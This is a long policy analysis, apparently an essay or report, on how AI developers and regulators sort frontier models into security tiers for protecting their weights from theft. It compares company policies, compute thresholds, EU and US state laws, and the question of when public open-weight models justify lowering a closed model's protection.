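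Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, the company would first look for a quick substitute, such as moving the weights to a small isolated network. If that was impossible, it would delete the weights. It would also compare any model still in training with the one that needed protection, and pause training if the new model became equally capable. The 2026 policy leaves more room for judgement. Anthropic commits to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

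A pause is much less disruptive if the developer can anticipate reaching the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and adapt the model. Effective compute expresses a model's improvement as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. The first version of the policy also had a safety buffer, with tests designed to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that only just passed could improve fourfold before its next test and still be a 1.5-fold increase short of that level.

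Whether a sixfold buffer is enough depends on how quickly models improve and how long security takes to build. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a sixfold increase takes about ten months. RAND hopes that developers can introduce its SL3 controls in six to twelve months, so the buffer would be roughly long enough. If progress were twice as fast, with effective compute growing 81-fold a year, the buffer would last only five months.

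The test interval also uses up part of the buffer. If the alarm could come a fourfold increase late and the security took a year to build, the developer would need a 36-fold buffer (4 × 9) at the normal pace. Doubling the pace would raise that to 324-fold (4 × 81), and the alarm would have to be set so low that almost any good model would trigger it. At that pace, it would be more practical to build the security before training starts.

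Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support a precise number, and because it had found that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. It lengthened the interval from three months to six because frequent deadlines had left its teams less time to improve the tests. These reasons are sensible, but the informal forecasts that replaced the buffer are no more precise, and outsiders can't easily check them. The 2025 policy did let the company set a limit below fourfold for further training if a model was just under a threshold.

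Starting a security upgrade early can be worthwhile even if the dangerous model may never appear. Suppose an upgrade takes a year to build, and there's a 30 percent chance that a model as dangerous as the biology model will appear in six months. Starting now, rather than waiting for the model, would make the security ready six months sooner. That saves $2 billion of expected harm if the model appears, or $600 million after allowing for the 30 percent chance. Bringing forward half a year of spending costs $100 million. Even then, the model would lack the extra security for its first six months, so the developer would need to keep it somewhere isolated or delay training.

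Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. The company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident prompted the delay. Six weeks isn't long enough to build a new security level from scratch, so the delay presumably gives the company time to finish work already under way.

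Anthropic may also be late to notice that it has crossed its AI research threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company told investors it might soon reach this threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again.

### Who checks the developer's verdict

Anthropic and OpenAI both make these decisions internally. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

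This is a problem because a developer that counts only its own losses, as in the last row of the table, has a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. If its policy sets no default tier, that finding can let it avoid paying for stronger security. A developer can also be tempted to rate a model too high, since a Critical rating is good advertising for a product aimed at security professionals. But it can advertise a model's abilities without paying to guard the weights, so the pressure towards too low a tier is probably stronger.

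Anthropic has added some checks. It shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report concerns anonymously. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, though the reviewers don't judge whether its conclusions were right. When it asks outsiders to judge a risk report, they can't have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements. METR appears to have used that kind of freedom. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of a risk report but agreed that the risk is low.

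OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists its tests for High and Critical biological capability separately, so readers can see which results were supposed to matter for each level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. These evaluations cover what Astra tends to do, so they don't show how much it could help someone who stole it.

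Both companies proposed stronger arrangements at the end of November 2026. OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training, so it could give early warning. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the published figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

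Amodei wants legislation that would require companies to assess security risks before training a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block internal use as well as public release. Independent evaluators would also work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. They could see a surprising test result the same week the developer does, when there might still be time to move the weights somewhere safer.

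## Sorting by computing power, law or government designation

Lawmakers mostly sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A law has to define which models it covers before anyone has tested them, and compute is one of the few relevant facts a developer knows that early. For example, a company with 20,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $140 million. The company can work this out before training starts, and a regulator can check the answer against the company's chips and electricity bills.

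A model can't lower its compute figure by detecting that it's being tested, and two people who count the operations should get roughly the same answer. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and small companies from rules meant for the largest developers.

Compute roughly indicates how much a model has learned, but not what it has learned about. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the main laws since then have each used a single compute threshold for every kind of model.

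### Where compute misleads

Training methods improve, so training a model to the same ability takes fewer operations each year. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, efficiency triples annually. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 in three years. A law with a 10^26 threshold would stop covering new models with that ability almost immediately, and one with a 10^25 threshold would stop covering them after about two years.

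Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier models' performance within a year. A small model can still take a lot of compute to train, because developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models had about 20 times as much data per weight as the 2022 "Chinchilla" research recommended for the best result from a fixed amount of compute. Even so, small models can fall well below the legal thresholds.

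For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025, roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At roughly six operations per active weight per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European Union's threshold and 3 percent of California's. Mathematics and programming are general abilities, so the case is only indirect evidence about dangerous ones.

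Distillation reduces the count further. A developer has a large "teacher" model generate answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. Suppose the student has 30 billion weights and is trained on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^23 operations. If the teacher uses 200 billion weights for each token, generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 more, at two operations per weight. The total, including the teacher's generation, is about 3 × 10^24. It excludes the teacher's own training, which is the source of most of the student's capabilities.

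The EU and California both count compute used after the main training run for reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems. But lawmakers can't count in advance the compute that users will spend running the model. A thief could run a stolen model on the same task repeatedly until it succeeded, without increasing its training compute.

Compute has better predicted who reaches a dangerous ability first. Astra and Anthropic's Mythos both came from companies with very large data centres. In June 2026 Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World (2026) that small models couldn't yet find security flaws on their own. He works in the industry and offered no test results, but nothing in the public record of 2026 clearly contradicts him. But if Epoch AI's one-year lag also holds for hacking, a model with the abilities Mythos had in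 April 2026 could fit on a consumer graphics chip by about spring 2027.

### The Diffusion Rule

The most detailed US security rules for model weights came from the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export regulation that never took full effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published it in January 2025. The Federal Register summary describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Dual-use models have both civilian and military uses.

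The control applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except those no better than the best public models. *The open weight paradox*, a critical forum post, puts that threshold at roughly double the compute of the most advanced models at the time, so the rule may have covered no existing model when it came out. The post calls the control largely symbolic because it left out published weights. That objection is reasonable for an export policy but weaker for a security rule, because anyone can download published weights without stealing them.

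AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces most of the text. A company needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. For recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed allies, BIS would normally refuse. Companies from the listed countries could use an exception if they stored the weights in a facility that met three sets of security conditions:

- The facility had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, along with nine extra controls. It also needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response.
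- The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface, and to allow only narrow functions on any interface that could leak the whole model within six months.
- The operator had to run an insider threat programme. It couldn't give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

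For a two-terabyte model, the six-month limit is about 127 kilobytes, or 21,000 words, a second. A popular chatbot would easily exceed that, so it would have to be restricted to functions such as answering prompts. An interface that would take seven months to leak the model could be much less restricted. RAND's example cap for SL4, 5 percent of the weights a year, is 40 times stricter than the six-month limit.

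Unlike RAND, the rule didn't specify a class of attacker. Its conditions seem meant to stop criminals, insiders and some of the ways a foreign government might recruit staff. It also required operators to give the weights the top FIPS 199 rating on all three scales, including availability, which has no bearing on theft.

The rule's best feature was that an accredited outside assessor, rather than the developer, had to certify compliance with the FedRAMP conditions every year. But the conditions applied only to exports and to data centres in a related approval programme. A developer could have kept a model in Texas under ordinary company security and needed FedRAMP High only to put a copy in Norway.

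Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) says companies had to comply by May 15, 2025. BIS (2025) allowed a full year for the security conditions. Before either deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes. It also promised a replacement. The export rule it issued in November 2026 concerns Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

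### The EU's security commitment

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The count includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data. The European Commission can accept a developer's argument that its model doesn't belong in the class, and it can designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities, size, users and other features.

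The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how a developer can meet the duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary but the AI Act is binding. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to show that its security is adequate.

Under the code, each developer sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. In setting the goal, the developer must consider what the model can do now and may soon be able to do. It then chooses measures to meet the goal. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

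ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists specific measures, including bans on copying weights to unmanaged devices, protection of the weights in storage and in transit, regular inspections of sites for unauthorised people or devices, and background checks on staff who might get access. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the appropriate measures depend on the Security Goal. A developer that aims to stop only criminals and insiders can therefore do much less than one that also aims to stop intelligence agencies.

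This is close to what a tiering scheme should do, because a more capable model calls for a more demanding goal. But the code doesn't specify which attackers a company must protect against for a model with given abilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend very different protection for a model that helps design new pathogens, and either might defend its choice under the code. The Commission's AI Office decides whether a company has done enough, and the Commission can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

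### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its weight security duties apply only to developers of such models whose yearly revenue, together with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

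These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a level of protection, so a company could comply by publishing a modest plan and keeping to it. A company that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 could owe up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The attorney general enforces the law, which doesn't require an outside audit.

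OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on compute thresholds, unlike the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for laws such as SB 53. So the company uses compute to determine which models the law covers and capability to decide which ones it considers risky. The Frontier Governance Framework lists security measures such as restricted outgoing connections and regular attacks by hired testers, but it doesn't specify which attackers these measures should stop.

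New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors", which sounds stricter than SB 53. To close the distillation gap, it also covered a student model if its teacher was a covered frontier model and the student's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, including the same focus on large developers. The attorney general can sue for penalties, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the companies.

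Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure aimed at frontier AI. If its scope also depends on a threshold of 10^26 operations, an audit or reporting duty would not cover a dangerous model below it.

### The order of June 2, 2026

The newest federal scheme sorts models by cyber abilities rather than computing power. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump ordered agencies to build a classified benchmark of these abilities and set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and cyber defence, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

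A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

The order is about reviewing models before release. Its opening section mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section instructs developers to secure their model weights. The terms on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to officials' access to models. These terms matter because a government team with a copy of a model would be another target for thieves, but they don't make the developer's own servers more secure. The order also tells prosecutors to prioritise people who use AI to break into computers, which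 would include a thief who used one model to steal another.

The administration finished the framework by early August. According to The Next Web, the benchmark and threshold are classified, and the White House decided not to publish the framework even though it is unclassified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, and that much of the industry doesn't know which models it covers. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four agencies for the details.

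OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to publish the results or even reveal that a review took place. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the benchmark put Astra above the threshold, so they can't use the result to check OpenAI's own Critical rating.

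On September 29, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee. The controls are mainly meant to stop models from hacking or helping with weapons. The accord has no formal enforcement, and theft of weights isn't among the dangers Baker Botts lists.

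### One small model under every rule

A hypothetical American start-up has $20 million in yearly revenue. It trains the 30-billion-weight student described above and rewards it for solving hacking problems, using about 3 × 10^24 operations in total. The resulting model is as good at cyberattacks as the best models of the previous year, and better than any model the public can download. The start-up keeps the weights closed and sells access to security firms in America and Europe.

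| Rule | Would it catch the model? | What it would require for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Rule, had it survived | No, the model is far below 10^26 operations | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and code | Only if the Commission designates it | Adequate security, against attackers the start-up names |
| SB 53 | No, the compute and the revenue are both too low | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | No, the developer is too small | Nothing |
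| SB 315 | No, if it uses a threshold of 10^26 | Nothing |
| June 2026 order | Possibly, if the start-up submits it | Nothing beyond terms for government access |
| Google DeepMind's policy, had DeepMind trained it | Yes, if it gives major help with attacks | SL2+ |
| OpenAI's policy, had OpenAI trained it | Yes, as High | Security controls with no RAND level |

European designation isn't certain either. Someone would have to notice the model and persuade the Commission to designate it, and the start-up could argue that a hacking tool isn't a general-purpose model. That argument might fail, because the student model was distilled from a general language model and can presumably still write essays.

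The June order uses the right kind of test for this model, but the model might never be tested. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the government would vet only American developers' top products and exempt lower-cost software. A start-up that has never seen the threshold also can't tell whether it should volunteer.

Even if a company the size of OpenAI had trained the same student model, SB 53 wouldn't cover the model, because it is too small. The distillation clause in New York's 2025 bill could have covered it if the teacher was a covered frontier model and training the student cost enough.

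The models that compute thresholds misclassify are also the easiest to steal. The student's weights take up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A thief could copy them over a one-gigabit connection in eight minutes, while a two-terabyte model would take hours. The thief could also run the student on one or two chips, so the hardware requirements that hinder someone who steals a giant model wouldn't protect it. A good sorting rule would treat small size as a reason for more protection once tests have shown that a model is dangerous.

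A compute threshold could still determine who has to test their models. Suppose a law required anyone who trains a model with more than 10^24 operations to run basic tests for dangerous abilities, at a cost of $1 million per model. If 100 new models qualified each year, the tests would cost $100 million a year. In the earlier biology example, leaving one dangerous model at the lower level cost society $3.8 billion a year. The tests would therefore pay for themselves if they had a 3 percent chance each year of finding one such model that developers would otherwise have missed.

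### Who should do the sorting

A developer knows its model earlier and better than anyone else, and only the developer can act on a surprising result the same day. But it has a financial reason to rate the model too low. That reason is stronger for the start-up in the example than for OpenAI, because SL3 security could cost the start-up more than it earns.

A regulator can require tests, fine companies and publish its reasons, but it needs people who can judge the results. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US government's AI testing body, has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report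 informally to a White House office. A body in that position couldn't reliably sort every frontier model into a tier, let alone small models.

A security agency knows the most about attackers. The NSA can test a model against secret flaws and knows which foreign services are trying to steal weights. It also wants to keep strong cyber models away from rivals, so it has less reason than a developer to rate them too low. But its expertise is in hacking and codebreaking, not pathogens, and the June order gives it no authority to sort models by biology or AI research capability.

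Secrecy is the bigger problem, because better security takes months to build and a company can't start preparing for a threshold it isn't allowed to know. A Semafor columnist defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber tools. That may justify hiding the test problems, but it doesn't justify hiding a plain description of the ability being tested for.

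The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first and leave the final decision to government agencies. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Their dependence on the Defense Department might make them slow to contradict it, but they would still be more independent than an auditor the developer hires. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

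Independent auditors are probably better at checking security than at sorting models into tiers, because they can check security against a list such as RAND's SL3 controls. Deciding whether a model gives "meaningful help" to novices requires scientists, long access to the model and a clear threshold. The Associated Press notes that the largest companies can limit what outside evaluators see.

Under the most sensible arrangement, legislators would set the thresholds in public and make the higher tier the default when a developer can't rule out danger. The developer would test the model first and protect its weights while waiting for a decision on the tier. Assessors with no financial stake in the result would confirm the tier, and a regulator would settle disputes. The NSA could use secret evidence to move a model to a higher tier but not to a lower one, because outsiders couldn't check a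 secret reason for weaker protection.

Congress may take up part of this in 2027. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

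## Lowering a model's tier when similar models are public

A tier that was right when a developer finished a model can become too high as others publish better open-weight models. The harm from a theft depends on what the thief could have got without stealing. If anyone can download a model that is just as good at designing pathogens as a developer's closed one, stealing the closed one adds little danger. Several rules let a developer relax its security when a model's marginal risk is low, meaning that the model adds little risk beyond that of the models and tools people already have.

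Once a model's own weights are public, guarding another copy has no value. If a different but equally capable model is public, the chance of theft is unchanged, but a theft would do less harm (H in the upgrade rule). It would still do some harm, because the developer would lose sales and its model may still be better at something.

### Which substitutes should count

Thieves might instead be able to steal a similar closed model from a rival with poor security. Google DeepMind's policy allows a lower security level partly on such grounds, but this is a much weaker reason than a public model. Suppose a rival has an equally dangerous biology model with a 10 percent chance of being stolen each year. The earlier $200 million upgrade, which would normally prevent $4 billion of expected harm a year, would still prevent $3.6 billion, or 18 times its cost. If the rival published its model, the upgrade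 would prevent almost no harm.

Two developers can also increase the risk of theft if each cites the other's weak security as a reason to lower its own model's tier. If each model has a 2 percent chance of being stolen per year in the stronger tier and a 10 percent chance in the weaker one, moving both to the weaker tier raises the yearly chance that at least one is stolen from about 4 percent to 19 percent.

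In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders that its ASL-3 security had to stop, treating jailbreaks as another substitute for stolen weights. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past a model's refusals on almost any request) was more likely to cause this than theft. A jailbreak may be more likely, but Anthropic can fix one, and a thief who posts stolen weights online also gives many people an unguarded model.

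Published weights are the one substitute for a closed model that nobody can take back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, stresses that developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's open models allegedly ended up in Chinese military use, which their licence forbade. A government ban would have a similar weakness. In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It might have stopped a law-abiding business from using them, but not someone planning a biological attack, so it wouldn't have been a reason to give an equally capable closed model more protection.

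### What the existing rules allow

The EU's code of practice exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download, and the abandoned Diffusion Rule exempted closed models no better than the best open one. The code doesn't exempt a model that only matches a public one, which is sensible because comparisons between models are rough. But both rules compare models as a whole, so an exempt model could still be better than public models at one dangerous skill. Exemption also removes all the protection the rule would have required, when the model might only need to drop one tier.

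OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as biology if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has created or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with evidence to support that claim. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The company's previous policy was to release nothing above medium risk.

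The clause doesn't mention theft. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI sometimes counts security controls as safeguards and sometimes lists them separately, so it isn't clear whether the clause covers them. If it does, the last condition would be almost useless, because a rival that publishes its weights has no protection against theft, and even a single password on OpenAI's copy would be "more protective". The decision would then depend on how carefully OpenAI judged the effect on overall risk.

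OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the framework doesn't require a public announcement each time this affects the result. This may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced the rewrite. OpenAI's chief scientist spoke then of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside the company, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

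Anthropic's 2026 policy has no fixed test for when a marginal-risk argument is good enough, but Anthropic has to explain itself when it uses one. The duty applies if the company finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because other developers' systems would pose much of that risk anyway. Its risk report must then:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors
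- explain how the comparison affected its assessment
- set out any benefits of keeping or advancing its models
- describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any report in which a marginal-risk argument plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. It plans to keep its biology protections at least as strong as they are now, so it could use a marginal-risk argument to delay SL4 but not to drop below its current level.

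Public models have less effect on the capability ratings themselves. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and for CBRN, DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. A model rated High therefore doesn't lose that rating because someone publishes an equally capable one. This is useful because it keeps the record of how dangerous a model is separate from how much risk its theft would add.

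### How far open models trail

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. It measured the lag as the time open models take to match a closed model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In 2024 Epoch AI had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, a range that Özcan and colleagues cite. Both newer figures are well below most of that range, but the methods differ, so the gap has probably narrowed less than a direct comparison would suggest.

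None of these figures shows when a particular closed model will have a public equal. They compare the best closed models with the best public ones, and a developer's second-best model may already have a public equal. They also depend on companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek continuing to publish their strongest models. A developer whose model is dangerous because of its biology skills can't learn much from a lag measured on hacking, and a general index mixes dangerous skills with harmless ones.

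A lag measured between public releases also leaves out the time a closed model spends inside the company before release. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an equally capable public model appears four months after that release, the weights were worth stealing for seven months.

### When to move a model down

In an invented example, the theft of a closed model would do $5 billion of harm for each month of lead it still has over public models. Once a public model matches it, anyone can download the same abilities, so a theft would do no additional harm. The stronger tier costs $200 million a year and is worth paying for when a theft would do more than $2.5 billion of harm. A theft would do that much harm with half a month of lead left, so the developer can move the model down a tier about two weeks before a public model matches it.

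| Lead remaining | Harm from a theft | Expected harm the stronger tier prevents, per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | $35 billion | $233 million |
| 4 months | $20 billion | $133 million |
| 1 month | $5 billion | $33 million |
| 2 weeks | $2.5 billion | $17 million |
| None | None | None |

Moving the model down two weeks before the public model is due gains the developer only about $4 million, because the stronger tier would cost about $8 million over those two weeks and prevent about $4 million of expected harm. If the public model arrives two months late, the closed model spends two and a half months under weaker security. That saves $42 million in costs but adds $104 million of expected harm, for a net loss of about $62 million. Even a 7 percent chance of such a delay makes it better to wait.

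A developer should therefore wait to lower a model's tier until a comparable public model is out and someone has tested it. The case for waiting is stronger if the developer has already built a secure cluster and keeping the model there costs only $20 million a year, because the higher tier is then worth paying for until a day or two before the comparable model appears. Returning to the higher tier can also be slow, so a developer that dismantles its SL3 controls too soon may not be able to correct the mistake quickly.

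### Is the public model really equal?

Average scores can hide a lead in one dangerous skill. Suppose two models each average 70 percent on ten tests. The open one scores 70 on all of them, while the closed one scores 97 on virology and 67 on the other nine. They would rank equally on a general index, but a thief who wanted to make a pathogen would much prefer the closed one.

Real models are uneven in their skills too. Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 trails the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News. These are the company's own claims, but they illustrate why a developer should compare the skills that put its model in the higher tier rather than average performance. If a model is in that tier for both biology and hacking, public models must match it in both before its tier is lowered.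 One public model could match it in biology and another in hacking, unless combining the two skills creates a new danger.

A public model can also have been trained without hazardous data. A developer might remove detailed papers on dangerous viruses before training, and the resulting model could do well on ordinary science tests but have learned little about making a weapon. Filling that gap is much harder than removing a trained refusal. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computing. That method uncovers what a model has already learned, whereas filling a gap requires finding the missing material and training the model on it.

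The developer should test the public model as an attacker would use it, after removing its refusals and fine-tuning it on whatever relevant material is available. OpenAI says that tests should include fine-tuning when a developer plans to release a model's weights. If the altered public model still does much worse than the closed one, the closed model should stay in its tier. In the earlier biology example, the stronger tier was worth its cost if the model had more than a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. By the same arithmetic, before lowering the tier, a developer should be at least 95 percent confident that a thief would gain nothing dangerous.

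A rival might still gain commercially from stealing a closed model that is cheaper to run or better at serving customers than a public one, even if the two are equally good at hacking. If the commercial loss from a theft were $1 billion in the worked example, total harm would fall to the break-even point of $2.5 billion when the model had nine days of lead left instead of two weeks. If the commercial loss were above $2.5 billion, the stronger tier would always be worth paying for. But preventing that loss mostly benefits the developer, which can decide for itself whether to buy the extra security, so a regulator has much less reason to require it.

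The most serious objection is that each release makes the next one easier to justify. A developer could publish a model that is 5 percent more dangerous than the best public one and argue that the marginal risk is small. The next developer could then do the same, and after 15 such releases public models would be about twice as dangerous.

Keeping the closed models in a high tier wouldn't stop this process, because thieves can download the public models anyway. Developers that publish slightly stronger models add to the dangerous abilities in public hands, while a developer that lowers its security only after a truly equal model is public does not. It makes sense to let marginal risk lower a protection tier, but a decision to publish should consider the absolute harm and the releases likely to follow.

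### Should some models stay unpublished?

Publishing a model is similar in effect to letting everyone steal it. In the biology example, weak security meant a 10 percent yearly chance of $50 billion of harm, or an expected harm of $5 billion a year. Publication would raise the harm to at least $50 billion, since everyone who wanted the weights would certainly get them. The benefits of openness would have to exceed that to justify publication.

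For most models, the benefits of public weights probably outweigh the risks, because the potential harm is so much smaller. The benefits Toh and Jain list are private use on a person's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies. The economic value is hard to measure, so Özcan and colleagues infer it from related figures, such as a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. That count suggests that many developers find open AI tools useful, though it is a poor measure of the tools' value.

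There is also a security argument for publishing strong models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness helps people find and fix flaws. Hugging Face had needed an open model that month to analyse the attack on its systems. Its experience supports the letter, but only for hacking. A developer could also help defenders by giving vetted security teams a closed model with fewer restrictions.

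Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he disagreed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, in The Indian Express, reports that his main example was biology. He worries that an attacker could quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years at best. His position is good for Anthropic, which sells closed models. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accuse the company of lobbying against Chinese competitors. Amodei denies this. He wants mandatory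 safety tests before release for open and closed models alike, which would be a burden on Anthropic too.

His point about biology seems right whatever his motives, and it doesn't conflict with much of the letter. Since software can be fixed much faster, publishing a model that finds software flaws could plausibly help defenders more than attackers once the worst flaws are fixed.

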